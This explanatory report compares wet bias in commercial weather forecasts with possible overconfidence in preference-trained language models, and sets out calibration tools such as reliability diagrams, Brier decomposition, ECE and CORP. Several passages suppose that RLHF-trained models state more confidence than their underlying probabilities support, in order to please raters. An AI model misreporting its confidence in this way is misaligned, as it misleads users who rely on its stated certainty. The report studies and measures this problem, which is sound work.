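# Audience-pleasing miscalibration in weather forecasting and in preference-trained language models

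## What does it mean for a stated probability to be honest?

A probability forecast gives the chance that something will happen, such as rain tomorrow in Chicago. Anyone who publishes forecasts can come under pressure to skew them, because audiences forgive some errors more readily than others. For example, some commercial weather services, including the Weather Channel, have at times put the chance of rain higher than the frequency with which it then rained, an error called wet bias. Similar pressure may affect language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models partly on the choices of people who compare answers, and those people may prefer answers that sound sure.

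Showing that a published probability is dishonest is harder than showing that it is wrong, because a forecaster can publish a mistaken figure in good faith or an accurate one without believing it.

### What a 20% chance of rain means

The probability of precipitation (PoP) is the stated chance that measurable rain or snow falls at a place within a set period. In the United States, "measurable" means at least 0.01 inch of water, with snow measured after melting. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *probability of precipitation* (2020) dates the term to 1966, when the US Weather Bureau (now the National Weather Service) began issuing these forecasts nationwide.

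The definition refers to a single point, so a 40% PoP for a county this afternoon means a 40% chance of rain at any given spot in the county between noon and six. It does not mean that rain will cover 40% of the county or fall for 40% of the afternoon. According to the National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability*, forecasters multiply their confidence that rain will form or arrive by the share of the area they expect it to cover. A forecaster who is 80% sure of showers over half the county gets 40%, and so does one who is 40% sure of rain over all of it. A listener cannot tell from the published number which of these the forecaster expects.

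Nobody can check a probability for honesty or accuracy until the forecaster and the checker agree on what event it refers to. Many people misunderstand the definition of probability of precipitation (PoP), but Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues pointed out that studies of public confusion had not settled whether people misread the probability or the event. If they misread the event, dropping the percentages would not help. Professionals are not much more united on the definition. Williams, Phan and colleagues (2015), in *Through the Eyes of the Experts*, surveyed more than 155 meteorologists and broadcasters and found that 43% saw little or no consistency in how their own field defines PoP, while only 8% thought the usage consistent.

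Checking a stated probability usually takes many forecasts, because only a forecast of 0% or 100% can be proved wrong by a single event, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* explains. Suppose a forecaster gives Tuesday a 20% chance of rain and it rains. Jason Samenow of the *Washington Post*, in NPR's *Confusion with a chance of clarity* (2014), explained a 20% chance as rain in "two of every 10 weather situations like it", and Tuesday may have been one of the two. The rain was twice as likely if the true chance was 40% as if it was 20%, so it slightly favours a rival who said 40%, but it refutes neither forecast.

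If a forecaster says 20% on a hundred days, about twenty of those days should be wet. If the days are independent, anything from roughly twelve to twenty-eight wet days would be unremarkable, but five or fifty would be very hard to reconcile with the forecasts. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is calibration, which meteorologists also call reliability. Events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and the same holds for every other stated probability.

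Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, apply the same definition to language models, with "the answer is correct" in place of rain. In their example, a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

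### Judgement, report and outcome

In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification (checking forecasts against events), distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between the forecaster's own estimate and the probability they publish. Quality is the match between the published forecast and the outcome. Value is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that people get from using the forecast to make decisions.

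Calibration is one aspect of forecast quality, which is how well forecasts match outcomes. Honesty, in the ordinary sense, means reporting what one believes. In forecasting this is called consistency, and good calibration does not establish it.

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 5% on each of a hundred days but publishes 20% every time, and rain falls on five of the days. The forecaster's judgement was sound, but the published figure did not reflect it. A colleague in another city believes 20%, publishes 20%, and also sees five wet days in a hundred. That colleague was honest but mistaken. Both records show a hundred forecasts of 20% and five days of rain, so comparing the forecasts with the rainfall cannot distinguish the two forecasters. If rain had instead fallen on twenty of the first forecaster's days, the inflated forecasts would have been well calibrated by luck.

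In *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, Brooks and Doswell (1996) examined 590 days of temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City. They said they could report nothing on consistency because they had no access to what the forecasters had thought. They added that consistency is the only one of Murphy's three kinds of goodness entirely under the forecaster's control, and that it is hard for anyone else to verify.

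In 1972, Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler sent 1,015 questionnaires to National Weather Service offices and got 689 back. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reported that about half of the forecasters were affected by their impressions of how the public interpreted the probability of precipitation (PoP). Some moved their forecasts towards a flat yes or no, and others towards the climatological probability, the long-run frequency of rain for the place and season. So forecasters' impressions of their audience were already influencing official probabilities half a century ago, though not towards rain in particular. These answers are self-reports and do not show how far the probabilities moved.

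A forecast's value can also differ from its quality. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide that a working group of meteorologists keeps online, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right and of little use to anyone. The guide adds that when missing an event would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, deliberately forecasting it too often may be justified despite the false alarms.

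That is a real argument for publishing a probability the forecaster does not believe. But the forecaster could publish an honest 10% and leave the airport to decide that 10% is enough to act on. An inflated figure suits only users whose costs resemble the ones the forecaster had in mind, and it misleads everyone else. Publishing the honest figure does assume that users can read a probability and choose their own threshold for acting. An airport's operations staff probably can, though it is less certain that a television audience can.

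### Two meanings of "hedging"

In meteorology, "hedging" occurs "whenever a forecaster's judgement and forecast differ", a 1978 definition by Murphy that Jolliffe quotes in *Playing the score*. Wilson and Ebert, in *What does "hedging" a forecast mean*, give the example of a forecaster who believes the chance of an event is 50% but issues 20% in the hope of a better verification score.

In everyday speech and in most writing on language models, hedging means avoiding commitment. A model hedges in this sense when its answer contains a phrase like "it may be" or "I'm not certain". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use the word this way, and say that a model that hedges on every response gives its users no signal.

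A forecast can be hedged in one sense of the word and not in the other. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is 70% likely and announces "rain today". Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, observes that such a flat statement implies a probability of 1. Most people would hear no hedge in it, but by Murphy's definition the forecaster has hedged by thirty percentage points. A colleague who shares that judgement and says "70%, so it may well stay dry" sounds evasive but has reported it exactly. Jolliffe notes this reversal, along with Murphy's view that the wish to eliminate hedging ought to push forecasters towards probabilities and away from flat predictions. From here on, this report uses "hedging" in the meteorological sense and "expressing doubt" for the everyday one.

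Murphy's definition does not cover motive. Earlier researchers worried mostly about forecasters who adjust their forecasts to suit a scoring system. In 1967, Murphy and Edward Epstein set out the tension in two statements that Jolliffe reproduces: forecasters should state their true beliefs, and forecasters who are being scored can be expected to shade those beliefs to get the best score. The solution is to use a score that forecasters cannot expect to improve by shading. No comparable solution exists when the reward is viewers' goodwill, because viewers do not react according to a chosen formula.

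### How developers make an assistant

A language model is also trained under several scoring systems in succession, and their order matters for any claim about where a skew comes from.

Developers first train a base model, a neural network that only predicts text. The training program shows the network a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then adjusts the network according to how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is a kind of forecasting, repeated billions of times, and the network gets its best expected score when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so misreporting them would not improve that score. But these are frequencies of wording, and text contains many confidently stated errors. A base model is also awkward to talk to. Given a question, it may continue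 with five more, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

Supervised fine-tuning deals with the awkwardness. Developers continue training the model on prompts paired with example answers, written by people or by other models. The model learns from these examples to answer like an assistant, including their ways of expressing doubt.

In the next step, the audience sees two or more answers to the same prompt, and each person marks the one they prefer. They may be judging accuracy, helpfulness, tone and length at once, often on subjects they lack the time or expertise to check.

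Human choices are slow and expensive to collect, so developers commonly use them to train a reward model, a separate network that scores any answer. In the usual design, the difference d between two answers' scores predicts the share of people's choices that would go to the higher-scoring answer, using the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead predicts about 73%. If people tend to pick the more assured of two equally accurate answers, a reward model that fits their choices well will score the more assured one higher.

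Preference training changes the assistant itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets a similar effect by training directly on people's comparisons of answers, without a separate reward model. Neither method's standard objective includes a term for calibration, so training rewards well-judged confidence only to the extent that the people comparing answers notice it and like it.

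Many developers now add reinforcement learning on problems that a program can grade, such as mathematics and code. This training rewards correct answers rather than answers people like, so a finished product can be overconfident for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences.

### Where a model's confidence shows

A weather service publishes one number per forecast. A model's confidence can take several forms, and they need not agree.

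A language model computes token probabilities whether or not anyone asks for them. Researchers can multiply these across an answer to get the probability of its exact wording, but this is not quite the probability that the answer is true. A model may divide its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", which make the same claim, and a long answer gets a lower probability than a short one merely because of its length.

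A stated percentage ("I am 80% sure") looks most like a probability of precipitation (PoP), and an auditor can treat it like one. A model usually gives a percentage only when the prompt asks for it, and the number changes with the wording of the request.

Words such as "probably" and "possibly" are more common in ordinary answers than percentages, and harder to interpret. The National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, publishes a table that ties such phrases to numbers, so that "slight chance" means 20%. Without a table, people can interpret the same phrase very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When their colleague Sherman Kent asked what odds each had in mind, their answers ranged from 1 to 4 (20%) to 4 to 1 (80%), according to Issues in Science and Technology. Chatbots provide no such table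 when they say "probably". Researchers call both percentages and words of this kind verbal confidence.

The last form is the unqualified statement, the model's equivalent of "rain today". Taken literally, it is a claim of certainty. Few people read every unqualified sentence that way, but a user who sees only the sentence cannot tell whether the token probabilities behind it were 99% or 55%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can be well calibrated in its token probabilities and badly calibrated in what it states, or the reverse, and that users rely on the text.

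Murphy's scheme applies only loosely to language models, with token probabilities as the judgement and the text as the report. Murphy and Winkler could ask forecasters what they believed, but it is an open question whether a model has beliefs in the relevant sense, and token probabilities are at best a stand-in for them. Researchers can measure a gap between the token probabilities and the text, but the gap alone would not show that human preferences caused it, still less that anyone intended it. Still, preference training gives language models an audience to please, as the weather services had, which raises the question of whether the models acquire a similar skew.

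## How do meteorologists check probabilities against outcomes?

Meteorologists match each published probability with the weather that followed and count how often each combination occurred. The invented record below covers 1,000 days for an honest forecaster who uses only three probabilities and judges all three correctly.

| Published chance of rain | Days | Wet | Dry | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
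| 5% | 500 | 25 | 475 | 5% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| All days | 1,000 | 205 | 795 | 20.5% |

A second forecaster makes the same judgements but dislikes publishing a probability as low as 5%, and so says 20% on the 5% days as well. This forecaster's record has only two rows: 800 days at 20%, of which 85 (10.6%) were wet, and the same 200 days at 60%. The forecasts therefore have a wet bias at the low end. This causes two problems, and an outsider can correct only one of them from the record.

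### The joint distribution

Dividing each count by 1,000 gives the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, p(f, x), where f is the forecast and x is the outcome. For example, dry days with a 5% forecast have a share of 0.475, and wet days with a 60% forecast have a share of 0.12. *A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) made this distribution the basis for checking forecasts. The distribution contains all the information in the pairs of forecasts and outcomes except the order of the days.

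Brown gives the example of a forecaster who may choose among thirteen probabilities for an event with two possible outcomes. A table of forecasts against outcomes then has 26 cells, but only 25 independent numbers, because the shares in the cells must add up to one. No single score can represent all 25, and Brown advises using several measures together.

Murphy and Winkler factor the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes in two ways. The calibration-refinement factorization, p(f, x) = p(x | f) · p(f), follows the rows of the table. It multiplies how often the forecaster used each probability, p(f), by how often rain followed, p(x | f). A listener who hears "20%" needs p(x | f), which is how often it rained after 20% forecasts.

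The likelihood-base rate factorization, p(f, x) = p(f | x) · p(x), works by column. It combines how often it rained, p(x), with what the forecaster published before wet days and before dry days, p(f | x). The honest forecaster's average forecast was 42% before wet days and 15% before dry ones. That gap of 27 percentage points measures discrimination, the ability to tell the two kinds of day apart in advance.

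Anyone who looks only at the wet days will miss the second forecaster's bias and may even prefer the biased forecasts, because they averaged 43% on those days, one percentage point higher than the honest forecaster's. The bias made the forecasts worse on the dry days, when they averaged 24% instead of 15%.

### Drawing and reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram compares published probabilities of rain with how often it rained. To draw one, meteorologists group the days by published probability and calculate the fraction of wet days in each group. They plot a point for each group, with the published probability on the horizontal axis and the wet fraction on the vertical axis, and add a diagonal line where the two are equal. For a forecaster who uses many different probabilities, JWGFVR suggests grouping them into ranges such as 0–5%, 5–15% and 15–25%.

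The honest forecaster's three points all lie on the diagonal. The second forecaster has one point on the diagonal, at 60%, and one well below it, where the forecast was 20% but it rained 10.6% of the time. Points below the diagonal indicate overforecasting, meaning it rained less often than the forecaster said, and points above it indicate underforecasting.

Overconfidence produces a different pattern, because an overconfident forecaster's low probabilities are too low and high probabilities are too high. Suppose a third forecaster publishes 1% in place of 5%, 10% in place of 20%, and 85% in place of 60%. The points at 1% and 10% lie above the diagonal and the point at 85% lies below it, so the line through them is flatter than the diagonal. This forecaster's average forecast is 20.5%, the same as the frequency of rain, so comparing averages would not reveal the error. An underconfident forecaster,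 who keeps every forecast too close to the base rate (the overall frequency of rain), gets a line steeper than the diagonal.

Most reliability diagrams come with a histogram of how often the forecaster used each probability. The histogram is drawn from the forecasts alone and shows how sharp they are. Brown describes a U-shaped histogram, with most forecasts near 0 and 1, as sharp, and a flat or bell-shaped one as not very sharp. The histogram also shows how much each point on the diagram matters, because a point far from the diagonal is a much more serious fault if the forecaster used that probability on most days than if they used it twice a year.

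Adding two more lines to the picture makes it an attributes diagram, which Bickel and Kim (2008) used for a commercial service in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*. The no-resolution line is horizontal, at the base rate of 20.5%. If every point lay on it, rain would be equally common after every forecast, and the forecasts would be useless for telling days apart. The no-skill line runs halfway between the horizontal line and the diagonal. At any point on it, the observed frequency of rain is as far from the forecast as from the base rate, so a listener would have done just as well with the base rate.

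Points above the no-skill line have positive skill only when the forecast is higher than the base rate, although Bickel and Kim describe them as skillful without that restriction. When the forecast is lower than the base rate, a point needs to be below the line. The second forecaster's 20% forecasts barely meet this condition, because rain fell on 10.6% of those days, which is only slightly closer to 20% than to the base rate of 20.5%. Those 800 days therefore add almost nothing to the forecaster's skill, nearly all of which comes from the 200 days at 60%.

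### How far from the diagonal luck can take a point

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points will miss the diagonal a little. Bickel and Kim drew a band around it to allow for this:

f ± 2.576 · √(f(1 − f)/N)

N is the number of times the forecaster used the probability f. If the true chance of rain is f on each of N independent days, the fraction of wet days has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)/N). In a normal distribution, 99% of values lie within 2.576 standard deviations of the mean, so a point would fall outside the band by chance about once in a hundred times.

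For 800 forecasts of 20%, the band runs from 16.4% to 23.6%, and the second forecaster's 10.6% is far outside it. With only 30 such forecasts, the band would run from about 1% to 39%, so the same bias would go undetected. It takes about 120 forecasts of 20% for an observed frequency of 10.6% to fall outside the band.

The formula needs some care in use:

- At 0% and 100% the band has no width, so a single contrary day puts the forecaster outside it. Bickel and Kim take this as a good reason never to publish either number.
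- The normal distribution is a poor approximation when N is small. Bickel and Kim dropped any probability with fewer than 40 forecasts, a cutoff they derived for f = 50%. The same reasoning would call for about 210 forecasts at 5%.
- A diagram with eleven points gives luck eleven chances. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has roughly a 10% chance of at least one point outside its 99% band.
- Wet days come in spells, and neighbouring towns share their weather. When the days are not independent, the true band is wider than the formula implies.

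Pooling can also mislead. Suppose a forecaster says 20% on 100 winter days, of which 30 are wet, and on 100 summer days, of which 10 are wet. Together they give 40 wet days in 200 and a point exactly on the diagonal, although the forecasts were too low in winter and too high in summer. JWGFVR therefore advises splitting a record into reasonably uniform groups, provided each group stays large enough to give a trustworthy result. Bickel and Kim split theirs by lead time, the number of days ahead being forecast. Distant weather is harder to predict, but a forecaster who knows little about next week can still be calibrated by staying near the base rate.

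### The Brier score and its three parts

A diagram shows where a forecaster goes wrong but does not rank forecasters against each other. To rank them, meteorologists often use the score from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), by Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier began the paper by noting that verification had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because people could not agree on a scale for how good a forecast was.

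The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 (0.2 squared) on a dry day and 0.64 (0.8 squared) on a wet one. The score is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by publishing the probability they believe.

Over the 1,000 days, the honest forecaster scores 0.120 and the second forecaster 0.131. In 1973 Murphy showed how to break such a score into three terms, which Brown and JWGFVR both set out:

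Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is x̄(1 − x̄), where x̄ is the base rate. It depends only on the weather and is largest when rain falls on half of all days. In the example it is 0.205 × 0.795, or 0.163.

The resolution term measures how far the frequency of rain among days given the same probability lies from the base rate. Meteorologists square this difference for each published probability and average the squares over all the days. A forecaster who sorts days into groups where rain is very frequent and groups where it is very rare gets a high value, which lowers the Brier score.

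The reliability term is the squared difference between the published probability and the frequency in each group, averaged over the days. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The name is confusing because a large term means poor reliability.

The skill score compares a forecaster with climatology, here the practice of forecasting the base rate every day. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to climatology's. When the base rate comes from the same record, climatology's Brier score equals the uncertainty term, and skill is (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty.

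The table below gives results for the three forecasters and for a fourth who forecasts a 20.5% chance of rain every day. The recalibration column shows the skill each forecaster would have after replacing each published probability with the frequency of rain on the days that received it.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Reliability term | Resolution term | Skill | Skill after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
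| Honest | 0.120 | 0 | 0.0432 | 27% | 27% |
| Says 20% on the 5% days | 0.131 | 0.0070 | 0.0390 | 20% | 24% |
| Exaggerates (1%, 10%, 85%) | 0.136 | 0.0163 | 0.0432 | 17% | 27% |
| Says 20.5% every day | 0.163 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Skill scores are better than Brier scores for comparing forecasts across climates. In a desert where rain falls on 2% of days, anyone who says 2% every day gets a Brier score of about 0.02. That looks far better than the honest forecaster's 0.120 but takes no skill. JWGFVR cautions that the skill score is unstable on small samples, especially for rare events. Brown adds that a base rate taken from the sample itself is a demanding standard, and indeed no forecaster could have known that rate in advance.

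Brown also describes a real case in which the more biased forecasts had more skill. Two experienced forecasters estimated the chance of icing on aircraft near several large American cities. Their outlooks for 12 to 18 hours ahead had almost no overall bias, averaging 52% when icing occurred in 52% of cases. Their forecasts for the next 1 to 8 hours were too high, averaging 46% when icing occurred in 35% of cases. When they forecast a 50% chance, icing occurred only about 25% of the time. Yet the short-range forecasts had a skill of 24%, against 17% for the outlooks. The forecasters could distinguish icing from no icing much better a few hours ahead, and this gain in resolution outweighed the loss in reliability. A biased forecast may therefore still be the more useful one, and a good overall score is not evidence that a forecaster is unbiased.

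### What recalibration can recover

The second forecaster's Brier score is 0.0112 worse than the honest forecaster's. Of that, 0.0070 comes from reliability and 0.0042 from resolution. (The parts, unrounded, add up exactly.)

Someone with the forecaster's record can remove the reliability loss without knowing any meteorology. Rain follows the forecaster's "20%" about 10.6% of the time, so they can read every later "20%" as 10.6%. If the forecaster's habits stay the same, this lowers the Brier score to 0.124 and raises skill from 20% to 24%.

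The loss of resolution is permanent. Of the 800 days labeled "20%", the forecaster believed the chance of rain was 5% on 500 and 20% on the other 300. Because all 800 now carry the same label, nobody can separate the two groups using the label alone. A gardener who would skip watering at 20% but not at 5% can't tell which days to skip, even after learning that the label really means 10.6%.

The exaggerating forecaster has the worst published score of the three forecasters, but still gives a different number for each of the three original judgements. Readers can therefore recover the honest forecaster's record exactly by reading 1% as 5%, 10% as 20% and 85% as 60%. Compared with a forecaster who rounds small chances up, one who exaggerates consistently can do more harm to people who take the numbers at face value, but less to people who recalibrate them.

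Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove in general that recalibration can reduce only the reliability part of a proper score and cannot restore information that a forecaster lost by merging unlike cases. In their example, half of all cases have a 90% chance of the event and the other half a 10% chance, and a forecaster says 50% every time. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gets a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who told the cases apart and said 90% or 10% accordingly would get 0.09. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) had already extended Murphy's kind of decomposition from the Brier score to proper scores in general and shown that being better informed improves the resolution term.

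### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort forecasts into bins, find the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, drop its sign, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in the bin. For N forecasts, of which n are in a given bin:

ECE = Σ (n/N) · |observed frequency − average forecast|

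The second forecaster has a gap of 9.4 points on 80% of the days and none on the rest, so the ECE is 7.5 points, or 0.075. Unlike a Brier score, the ECE can easily be read as a typical distance between forecast and frequency. But it leaves out two things.

ECE does not measure resolution. The honest forecaster has an ECE of zero, and so does the forecaster who says 20.5% every day. Ranking by ECE alone would tie these two and place the useless constant forecast above the second forecaster, who has 20% skill.

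The ECE also omits the sign of the error. If someone had said 1.25% on the second forecaster's 800 days, 10.6% of which had rain, the gap would again be 9.4 points and the ECE again 0.075, even though these forecasts would have a strong dry bias. To recover the direction, *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. It counts a forecaster as overconfident when the outcome they favour, the one given more than 50%, happens less often than stated.

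Under their definition, a wet bias (overstating the chance of rain) counts as overconfidence only when the forecast chance of rain is above 50%. A forecaster who gives rain a 20% chance gives dry weather an 80% chance. If those days stay dry 89% of the time, the forecaster has overstated the chance of rain but is underconfident. An auditor therefore has to say which event a probability refers to before calling an error overforecasting or overconfidence.

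The choice of bins also affects the result. Suppose a forecaster says 10% on 100 days and 30% on another 100, and it rains on 20 days in each group. With separate bins, each gap is 10 points and the ECE is 0.10. With a single bin from 0% to 40%, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 20%, so the ECE is zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that errors can cancel within a bin in this way.

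Narrow bins bring the opposite problem, because with few forecasts in each bin, luck alone moves the observed frequency away from the forecast. ECE ignores the sign of these errors, so they add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 20% on 100 days will on average show a gap of about 3 points. Berta and colleagues point out that the usual estimate of ECE is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model.

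How forecasts are grouped into bins matters little for a weather service that publishes only multiples of ten, because each published value can be its own bin. It matters much more for computed probabilities such as 31.27%, which may never repeat. Language models can also leave many bins nearly empty. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that a model's three most common confidence values made up at least 78% of its answers.

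### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, showed that the appearance of a reliability diagram can depend on the number of bins. They plotted the same rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, from July to September 2016, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The three diagrams looked drastically different, so an analyst could have chosen the one that best supported a preferred conclusion.

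Their alternative, CORP, takes the choice away from the analyst. It relies on one assumption, that the true frequency of rain never falls as the forecast rises. The method then works as follows:

1. Sort the forecasts from lowest to highest, and write a 1 or a 0 beside each for rain or no rain.
2. Wherever a value is followed by a lower one, merge the two and give both their average.
3. Repeat, merging whole groups where necessary, until the values never fall.

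Suppose the forecasts are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The 1 at 20% comes before a 0 at 30%, so those two merge and get ½ each. The next value is 0, which is lower than ½, so it joins them and all three get ⅓. The final sequence is 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1. The forecasts from 20% to 40% now form one bin without anyone having chosen its edges. Statisticians call this procedure the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm.

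The values it produces are also recalibrated probabilities, so CORP has its own version of Murphy's decomposition. Miscalibration is how much the recalibrated values improve on the original forecasts' score, and discrimination is how much they improve on the score from always forecasting the base rate. When forecasters use a few fixed probabilities and rain is more frequent at higher ones, as in the 1,000-day example, these equal Murphy's reliability and resolution exactly.

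Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four forecasts at Niamey on 86 days, with an uncertainty term of 0.244. The skill column follows from their scores.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | −9% |
| Climatology-based reference | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 4% |
| Statistically corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 5% |
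| Statistical model from past data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 16% |

The European ensemble runs a leading weather model many times and uses the share of runs with rain as its probability. At Niamey it scored worse than forecasting the base rate, though only the statistical model was better at telling rainy days from dry ones. When the ensemble's probability was between about 17% and 38%, it rained on only 12.5% of days. Perfect recalibration would have lowered its Brier score to 0.200, better than the uncorrected statistical model's. That score is optimistic because the recalibration uses the same 86 days it is scored on. The statistically corrected version of the ensemble is a fairer guide to what correction achieves in practice, and it reached only 0.232.

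CORP diagrams can also include a band showing how much the curve could vary by chance if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated. The software simulates many records by generating rain at random with the published probabilities, then redraws the curve for each. The band encloses the middle 90% of these curves. Like Bickel and Kim's formula, this method assumes that the days are independent or at least interchangeable.

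Other researchers have kept ECE but tried to estimate it better. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the ECESweep method, which keeps adding bins as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, measure calibration without bins. They sort the forecasts, subtract each forecast from its outcome to get an error, and average the products of neighbouring errors. If the forecaster is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and their products average to zero. If forecasts near 20% are too high, the errors there tend to be negative, and the product of two negative errors is positive. The product of two positive errors is positive too, so this measure also doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low.

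Chatterjee and Barber also restate that no method can estimate ECE accurately for every possible forecaster, however long the record. A forecaster could be too high at 20.1%, too low at 20.2%, and so on without any pattern, and no one could detect this from a finite record. Every method therefore needs some assumption about how smoothly the errors vary. For forecasters whose errors change gradually, which Chatterjee and Barber consider the usual case, their measure comes very close to the squared version of ECE.

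Berta and colleagues instead use recalibration to estimate calibration error. They fit a correction on one part of the record and measure how much it improves the forecasts on another part. On average, a poor correction can only understate the error, whereas binning tends to overstate it. On test problems with a known calibration error, most methods that fitted and measured on the same data overestimated it in 69% to 98% of trials, while versions of their own method did so in 13% to 34%. The same procedure estimates the overconfident and underconfident parts of the error separately, so an auditor can report both the direction and the size of a skew.

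## Did commercial weather services skew their forecasts to please viewers?

The best-known account of wet bias comes from Nate Silver, a statistician famous for election forecasts, in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise* and a *New York Times Magazine* article from the same year. Curry's *The weatherman is not a moron* excerpts the article at length. According to Silver, for years when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. He attributed this to viewers forgiving a forecast of rain when the day stays fine but cursing the forecaster when unexpected rain spoils a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the company, told him that "if it has zero bias in precipitation, we'd probably be in trouble."

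Silver goes further in the book, in passages that a reader copied into the comments on Econlib (2014), an economics blog. He calls most commercial forecasts wet-biased, "probably deliberately so", and says the Weather Channel's bias is deliberate. He says that the bias grows as forecasts get further from the government's data and closer to the consumer, and that commercial forecasters avoid 50% because it looks indecisive. In his account, the National Weather Service, which sells no advertising, is honest and well calibrated.

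Retellings state the claim even more strongly. Gizmodo's *Why do we force weather forecasters to lie to us* says that services raise a 10% chance to 20%, and Cook (2012), in *Accuracy versus perceived accuracy*, describes them as "reporting 20% when they predict 5%". Both describe forecasters who believe one probability and publish another, which rainfall records alone cannot show.

### The 20% days

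Silver's figure matches one that Bickel and Kim had published four years earlier. Every morning from November 2004 to January 2006, they saved the ten-day forecasts on weather.com, because the company did not archive them. They began with one city in each state and dropped eight where the nearest suitable weather station was more than 20 kilometres away. The remaining 42 cities yielded 169,163 forecasts, each giving the chance of rain between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m.

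The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of same-day rain on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on 5.5% of them. With that many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's figure would rarely fall outside 18.5% to 21.5% by chance. Forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, and Bickel and Kim advised users to take them at face value.

Across all same-day forecasts, the average probability of rain was 23.2%, but rain fell 18.0% of the time, a mean error of +5.2 percentage points. The probabilities add up to about 4,027 expected wet days in the 42 cities, 906 more than the 3,121 that occurred. The 20% forecasts account for about 715 of those 906 extra days, or nearly four-fifths.

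The error was larger in the warm months, April to September (+0.086), than in the cool months (+0.029). This fits Silver's picnic explanation, since summer rain spoils more outdoor plans. Another possible reason is that summer showers are often scattered, which makes their location hard to predict. Same-day forecasts had about half as much skill in the warm months (22.5%) as in the cool ones (44.3%).

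The 5.5% figure from the same-day test may overstate the wet bias. Bickel and Kim collected the forecasts at 11:30 a.m. Central time and disregarded rain that had already fallen, because they understood a same-day forecast to cover only the remaining hours. If some forecasts still included the chance of rain earlier that morning, this method would exaggerate their wet bias. The next-day forecasts don't have this problem, because the researchers checked them against the full twelve hours. Those forecasts were also miscalibrated at 20% and below, and their mean error was +0.034, so there was still a wet bias.

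The company's method of combining hourly forecasts cannot explain the wet bias either. It published the highest hourly chance of rain as the chance for the whole daytime period. The chance of rain at some point in twelve hours is at least as high as the chance in any single hour, so this rule alone would have made the forecasts too dry.

### An editing tool with a cutoff at 30%

Bickel and Kim suggest a cause for the low-end errors that does not involve viewers. They worked closely with Rose, then a meteorologist and software designer at the company, to understand how it made its forecasts. Some of their correspondence dates from December 2007, according to the conference version of the study (Bickel and Kim, 2008).

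Computers produced the first draft of the forecast. For the first six days or so, human forecasters could then change the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", but could not edit the probabilities directly. An algorithm then searched for the smallest change to a set of weather variables that would make them match the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the software appears to have treated all probabilities below 30% as nearly interchangeable.

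Suppose the computer's draft gave a 40% chance of rain and the forecaster, who thought rain very unlikely, changed the description to "partly cloudy". The tool would lower the probability to just under 30%, the smallest change that makes the forecast dry. The forecaster might have believed the chance was 5%, but had no direct way to enter that number. Edits like this would leave the probability too high on many dry days. This last point is an inference from the tool's design, and Bickel and Kim say only that the bias "could be a by-product" of it.

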